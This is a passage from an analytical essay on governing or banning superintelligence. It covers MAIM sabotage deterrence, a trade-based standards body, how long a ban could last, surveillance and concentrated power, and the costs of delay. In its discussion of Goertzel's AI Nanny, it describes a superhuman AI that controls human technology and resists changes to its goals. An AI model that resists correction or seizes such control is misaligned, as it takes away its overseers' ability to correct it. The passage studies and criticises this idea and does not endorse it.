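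MAIM needs no world government and no vote in the Security Council. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM by arguing that states will threaten sabotage anyway once they understand what a rival's superintelligence could do to them, so they should make the threats orderly. The plan still depends on several assumptions that may not be true.

Deterrence requires rivals to be able to detect a state's attempt to build superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that spies who count chips and data centres could miss progress that comes from a better method. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Spies could also wrongly conclude that a state ordering many chips for a national cloud service was preparing to build superintelligence.

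Research automation is especially hard to see from abroad because it increases gradually. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) expects states to advance in steps too small to justify an attack. It also finds the plan circular, because a state would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections but would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could measure the speed-up only roughly, so a foreign intelligence service would probably do worse.

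Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise limits. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold. They also point out that most forecasts have an intelligence explosion taking months or years, which would leave time to react. This is a fair answer to the demand for an exact line, but it is less useful to a government that can't tell whether its rival is close to any line.

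To be effective against a state that refuses, sabotage must be able to stop its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja note that AI companies are vulnerable at present because their security is lax and the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground. But MIRI doubts that attacks would do more than slow a project down. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, but both sides kept advancing.

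Suppose a project needs 12 months of undisturbed work and saboteurs strike every six months. If each attack destroys two months' work, the project finishes after 16 months. If each destroys four months' work, it finishes after two years. To stop it from ever finishing, the saboteurs would have to destroy all the work done since their last attack every time, even as the target improved its defences.

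**The state must believe the threat and fear it enough to stop.** Let *B* be the value of succeeding, *q* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *C* the cost to the state if it does. Leaving aside the danger of the technology itself, defiance does not pay if

*q* ≥ *B* / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* is 10, sabotage has to work 91% of the time when *C* is 1, but only half the time when *C* is 10. Sabotage that destroys only the project keeps *C* low, and researchers at the RAND Corporation add that a state loses about as much by giving up a project voluntarily as by having it destroyed in an attack. Unreliable sabotage therefore has to be backed by a threat of wider punishment, which is more dangerous to carry out and harder to believe.

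Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. The state would have to spend money and time guarding against attack, and it would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. This is reasonable if the aim is delay. They hope to hold off superintelligence "for some years" until states find something more stable, which is much less than permanent prevention.

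**The attacks must not start a war.** A state that believes its rival is about to strike has a reason to strike first, even if neither wanted a fight, and that reason grows stronger the less each can see of what the other is doing. Better security could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which prefers deterrence to a race, warns that if projects became very hard to hack, missile strikes would be the only credible threat left.

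According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM thus needs security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let rival states look in and interfere. Companies would have little control over which intruders got through.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the danger of war on the race itself. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might consider a preventive war even if no one had published a theory of deterrence, and agreed warnings could give it alternatives. They are right that refusing to discuss sabotage would not remove the risk of it. But a public doctrine could also persuade governments to prepare attacks they would not otherwise have considered, and a mistaken attack on a nuclear power could be catastrophic even if no one ever built a superintelligence.

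MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of chips. Rivals could detect these more easily and would have longer to respond. But states would have to give up a lot of useful AI, so the threat would enforce something close to a ban. Other strategists would rather reduce the fear of losing. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want countries to be able to withstand a rival's breakthrough. These ideas might prevent a war over superintelligence, but they would not stop it from being built.

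### A standards body without inspectors

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would use trade instead of sabotage. Trager (2026), writing in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, sees little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China for now and proposes an international standards body that governments could set up within months.

His main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It judges whether each country's laws and regulators are good enough, without sending inspectors into banks, and puts countries that fail on a grey list or a blacklist. Banks avoid blacklisted countries because a mistake there can bring enormous fines and end the relationships they need to handle dollars. The organisation has grown from 16 members to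 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

An AI body could require countries to make their companies accept outside monitoring and safety tests. It could ban models that pose serious biological risks, and allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. Members could refuse AI products from badly regulated places and stop selling to them. The Netherlands could withhold its chip-printing machines, Germany its optical equipment and South Korea its memory chips. Cloud companies and AI developers would supply data to help the body monitor compliance.

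Trager expects the United States and China to join, particularly if their trading partners do. The body would avoid China's objection to foreign inspectors, and neither country would have to sign a treaty. Smaller countries could start without them. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a similar proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. Countries such as India, Japan and Brazil would join EU members in requiring safety tests and independent audits for access to their combined markets.

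An international body with the power to blacklist countries could do a good deal about a small state that offered itself as a haven for reckless developers. The state would need foreign chips, foreign customers and probably foreign cloud services, and a blacklist could cut it off from all three. The body could also raise standards in countries that had not yet written any. Because it would work through trade, it would not need the Security Council's permission.

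A blacklist would be much weaker against secret work. Anyone can read a country's laws, but a government with excellent laws could still run a hidden military project. Data from cloud companies would not cover an army's own computers. A blacklist also takes time to do economic damage. North Korea and Iran have been on the financial blacklist for years and have not given up their nuclear programmes.

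The Financial Action Task Force has been more lenient with a great power. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but resisted Ukraine's requests to blacklist it. Putting the United States on an AI blacklist would be even harder, because several of the countries that make essential chip equipment rely on American military protection. If they were frightened enough, those countries could still refuse to supply American companies, which could not quickly replace Dutch machines or Taiwanese factories. But a company that already had enough chips could continue its research during the dispute.

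Trager's standards would permit supervised recursive self-improvement. A country could follow every rule in his proposal and still reach a singularity if its supervisors thought the next step was safe.

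## How long a ban could last and what it would cost

Even if governments could stop every violator they caught, the argument for prevention also requires a ban to last for as long as a singularity remains possible (its seventh premise). Nobody knows how long that will be. Delaying a singularity would require a ban to last only for a limited time.

If a ban has the same chance *h* of failing every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*.

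| Yearly chance of failure | 15 years | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 46% | 8% | 0.6% | Almost none |
| **2%** | 74% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
| **0.1%** | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The nuclear record is closer to the upper rows. In 56 years one country, North Korea, has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, a rate of a little under 2% a year. Counting India and Pakistan, which never joined but first tested bombs after the treaty came into force, raises the rate to about 5%. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and superintelligence may be much harder to build than a bomb.

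A ban with any constant yearly risk of failure, however small, will almost certainly fail eventually. It has a real chance of lasting forever only if that risk keeps falling. If the risk started at 2% a year and halved every twenty years, the ban would have about a 55% chance of never failing. If the risk instead doubled every twenty years, the ban would have less than a 7% chance of lasting fifty years.

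Cheaper computing would raise the yearly chance that a ban fails, and suspicion might too. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that would rather keep the ban might therefore break it because it feared that someone else already had.

The chance could also fall as inspectors gained experience and fewer people trained for the forbidden research. Habit might prolong a ban too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares repeated delay to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Officials could postpone the end of a temporary ban each time the agreed date arrived, until it became permanent without anyone having chosen that. Bostrom regards this as a danger, especially under one dominant power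 or an international body with wide discretion. Rivalry between several developers would probably end the delays.

In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) would welcome postponing strong AI indefinitely, until it was safe, but thinks history suggests that people shouldn't count on such a delay.

### What a temporary ban would buy

MIRI's draft agreement is meant to buy time for alignment research. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the halt:

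- Alignment researchers have a record, going back years, of solving the problems they work on.
- There is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A globally monitored project does the development, with due caution.

Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before lifting a ban. How long the ban lasted would depend heavily on how expert consensus was defined, which is still undecided. The condition might never be met if every serious expert had to agree, but if a simple majority of a panel were enough, a government that wanted to resume development could try to choose the panel.

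Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They accept that five years could reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard alignment is, and governments that had prepared for a long halt could still end it early. They reject a short pause in which AI systems do the alignment research, because early systems may not be good enough, more capable ones are more dangerous to build, and it would be hard to be confident that the systems doing the research were aligned or under control.

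Bostrom would stop later than MIRI. He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then test the system itself and use its help. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. MIRI wants to stop earlier because a dangerous model would already exist by then, and limits on new training would no longer be enough.

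Each plan has a serious weakness. Bostrom's pause would start when the pressure to use the system was greatest. MIRI's plan would limit researchers to studying old and medium-sized models, so they could build a track record only with systems unlike the ones they fear.

### Whether only total control could make a ban secure

Kurzweil thought only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop technical progress. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argues more carefully for a related conclusion, starting from a thought experiment about "easy nukes".

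In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the physicists would have guessed the reason, and somebody would have talked. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informants and raided homes. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. If one person in a million were willing to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today.

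Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

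A general defence would need extremely effective policing within countries and strong government above the national level. In Bostrom's most extreme example, the "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The system would take many years to build, so a government that started only after the dangerous invention appeared would be too late.

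A ban on superintelligence doesn't need anything like this in 2026, because inspectors can still ignore nearly all ordinary computers. Bostrom treats a race to superintelligence as a problem of incentives among a few powerful actors, and sees global governance as the main remedy. He thinks domestic surveillance could help by making treaties easier to verify, but could also worsen conflict between states.

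A ban could therefore delay dangerous AI without total control, as long as such AI still needs a large data centre. The claim that only total control could secure a permanent ban would be much closer to the truth if one home computer were eventually enough. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

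Policing and global government together come close to what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton. This is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that people everywhere enforced on one another. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, since political organisation has already grown from bands of hunters to states and international bodies.

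A singleton could make a ban very unlikely to fail in any given year, because no rival government would be left to break it. But it would remove the usual remedies for bad government. When one country adopts ruinous policies, its competitors overtake it, some of its people leave, and reformers can point to places that are better run. Under a bad world government, people would have nowhere to go and perhaps nothing to compare it with. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. He also thinks surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable, in which case a tyranny could last as long as a ban.

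### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks nobody can halt technical progress, and that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he therefore proposed building an AI that is smarter than people but limited, and connecting it to worldwide surveillance and a huge number of robots. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work and would strongly avoid actions that most people would oppose. It would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

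Goertzel wanted the AI nanny to give people time to work out what kind of singularity they want. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a version that would prevent a singularity "eternally", and presents the nanny as a plausible example of Chalmers's motivational defeaters.

Goertzel's AI nanny might prevent an intelligence explosion, since its goals would include a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence. But switching it on would itself begin a singularity. Goertzel calls it only mildly superhuman, yet he suggests it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, and apes have very little say in what humans do. The nanny would decide which technologies people could have, and it would drive a great deal of progress as it cured diseases and ended scarcity. The proposal is better described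 as an attempt to choose a slow and fairly gentle singularity.

Building the nanny AI would require the research that a ban on superintelligence is meant to stop. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* mentions an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a nanny AI safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel replies that it would be much easier, because the nanny would not have to preserve its goals while redesigning itself. That removes one hard problem, but the builders would still have to specify the goals well enough the first time, since the nanny would resist changes to them. Goertzel answers only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might discover a fatal flaw after the nanny had taken control.

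The AI nanny would have a 90% chance of working properly for 200 years only if its chance of failing each year were about one in 1,900 or lower. Goertzel concedes that setting it up would require a world government of sorts, created either by one party acting without permission or by much closer cooperation between the most powerful states.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Critics of surveillance object that someone else will inherit the monitoring system, even if the officials who build it are honest. They can make this objection while accepting that superintelligence is dangerous. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in homes that the authorities may switch on only with a warrant. The authorities might obey the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government that panicked or meant harm would already have them.

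If there is a 0.5% chance each year that someone captures the surveillance system enforcing the ban and turns it against the public, the chance over a century is 39%. People who wanted to take it back would have to organise under its surveillance. Long before any such capture, people might stop saying anything unpopular because they knew that everything they did was recorded.

Such a system would often make mistakes because the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. Bostrom mentions the possibility of jailing anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. Among prisoners close to that threshold, 99 out of 100 would be innocent. He expects that the public would support a policy that jailed about that proportion of innocent people after several cities had been lost.

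Secrecy would make such mistakes harder to correct, because a government can't fully explain why it forbids some research without telling people what to look for. When Howard Morland published secrets of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, he argued that letting a few experts declare subjects off-limits protected the nuclear establishment.

Heavy surveillance could weaken the ban. Hughes argues that the main threats come from secret military programmes and from groups hidden in closed regimes, and that open societies are better at finding them. Unions, campaigners and independent advisers can investigate and raise the alarm. A government that watched everybody would frighten the whistleblowers that inspectors rely on, and its officials would be best placed to hide a banned project. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military and make a coup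 easier.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. A private company will probably build superintelligence, perhaps with help from government agencies, and between one and ten people might then control the most powerful technology in the world. A ban would give other people time to set up institutions that could restrain those few. Governments could also limit the inspectors' powers, share control among several countries and publish how the system works.

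This reply assumes that the builders of a superintelligence could control it, which Scher and colleagues themselves doubt. If nobody could control it, the case for a ban would rest mainly on the danger of extinction. But the reply is a good answer to the many opponents of a ban who expect developers to keep control, because a controllable superintelligence would be very useful to a dictator.

The reply is also a much better defence of MIRI's draft than of the Panopticon, because the draft's inspectors would deal with AI chips and specialist researchers, and most people would never meet an inspector. The draft would become harder to defend if cheaper AI forced inspectors to monitor more people. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that several independent parties must agree before it operates and each official sees only the information they need. He does not say how likely anyone is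 to achieve this.

### Medicine, growth and natural dangers

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. The lost growth could be very large. If AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, as Erdil and Besiroglu think possible, the economy would be about 14 times as large after ten years, compared with about 1.3 times as large at 3% a year. The world would give up that growth under a permanent ban but only postpone it under a temporary one.

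The larger loss could be in medicine. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and that a superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. He compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 if it kept their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it immediately then increases life expectancy if

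(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting may be better than either launching now or never launching, because safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *k*)].

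Here *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m* is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), and *k* is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). A result below zero means launching at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
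| **50%** | None | 9 years | 4 years |
| **80%** | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

Waiting gains little if safety work is slow, and only a short wait is needed if it is fast. Bostrom also finds that people who discount the distant future or dislike taking risks with their lives should often wait longer, while giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor favours an earlier launch.

The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die every year, but the actual figure is 62 million deaths a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die in the next ten. With the actual death rate in the formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less because the present population would age. This makes a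 much stronger case for a moratorium, though eleven years is still far short of a permanent ban.

The model also counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, and Bostrom notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be worthwhile on a view that includes them. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic expects people to quote it as a general argument for speed. The reply is that counting only existing people is just one part of a more plausible moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the acceleration he sees in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

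A well-designed ban would also give up less than the comparison with surgery implies, because it could leave specialised medical AI in use. If such tools slowed ageing, people would be less likely to die while waiting for safer AI. Bostrom gives the example of a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years. People could then wait 50 years with a lower risk of dying than they now face in ten years. Someone who wants a long ban therefore has a strong reason to support medical research while the ban lasts.

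Hughes includes ageing among the natural dangers people would still face if they gave up technology, since research on it might save billions of lives this century. This objection is strong against Joy's broad relinquishment but weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone, because people can develop vaccines and track asteroids without superintelligence.

Natural dangers are also unlikely to wipe out humanity soon. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If the risk of natural extinction were even 1% a century, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a trillion. This calculation is somewhat less reassuring because only survivors can do it. A more realistic worry is a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people without ending the species. If a ban lasted for centuries, people would have to get through several such pandemics without whatever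 help a superintelligence could have given.
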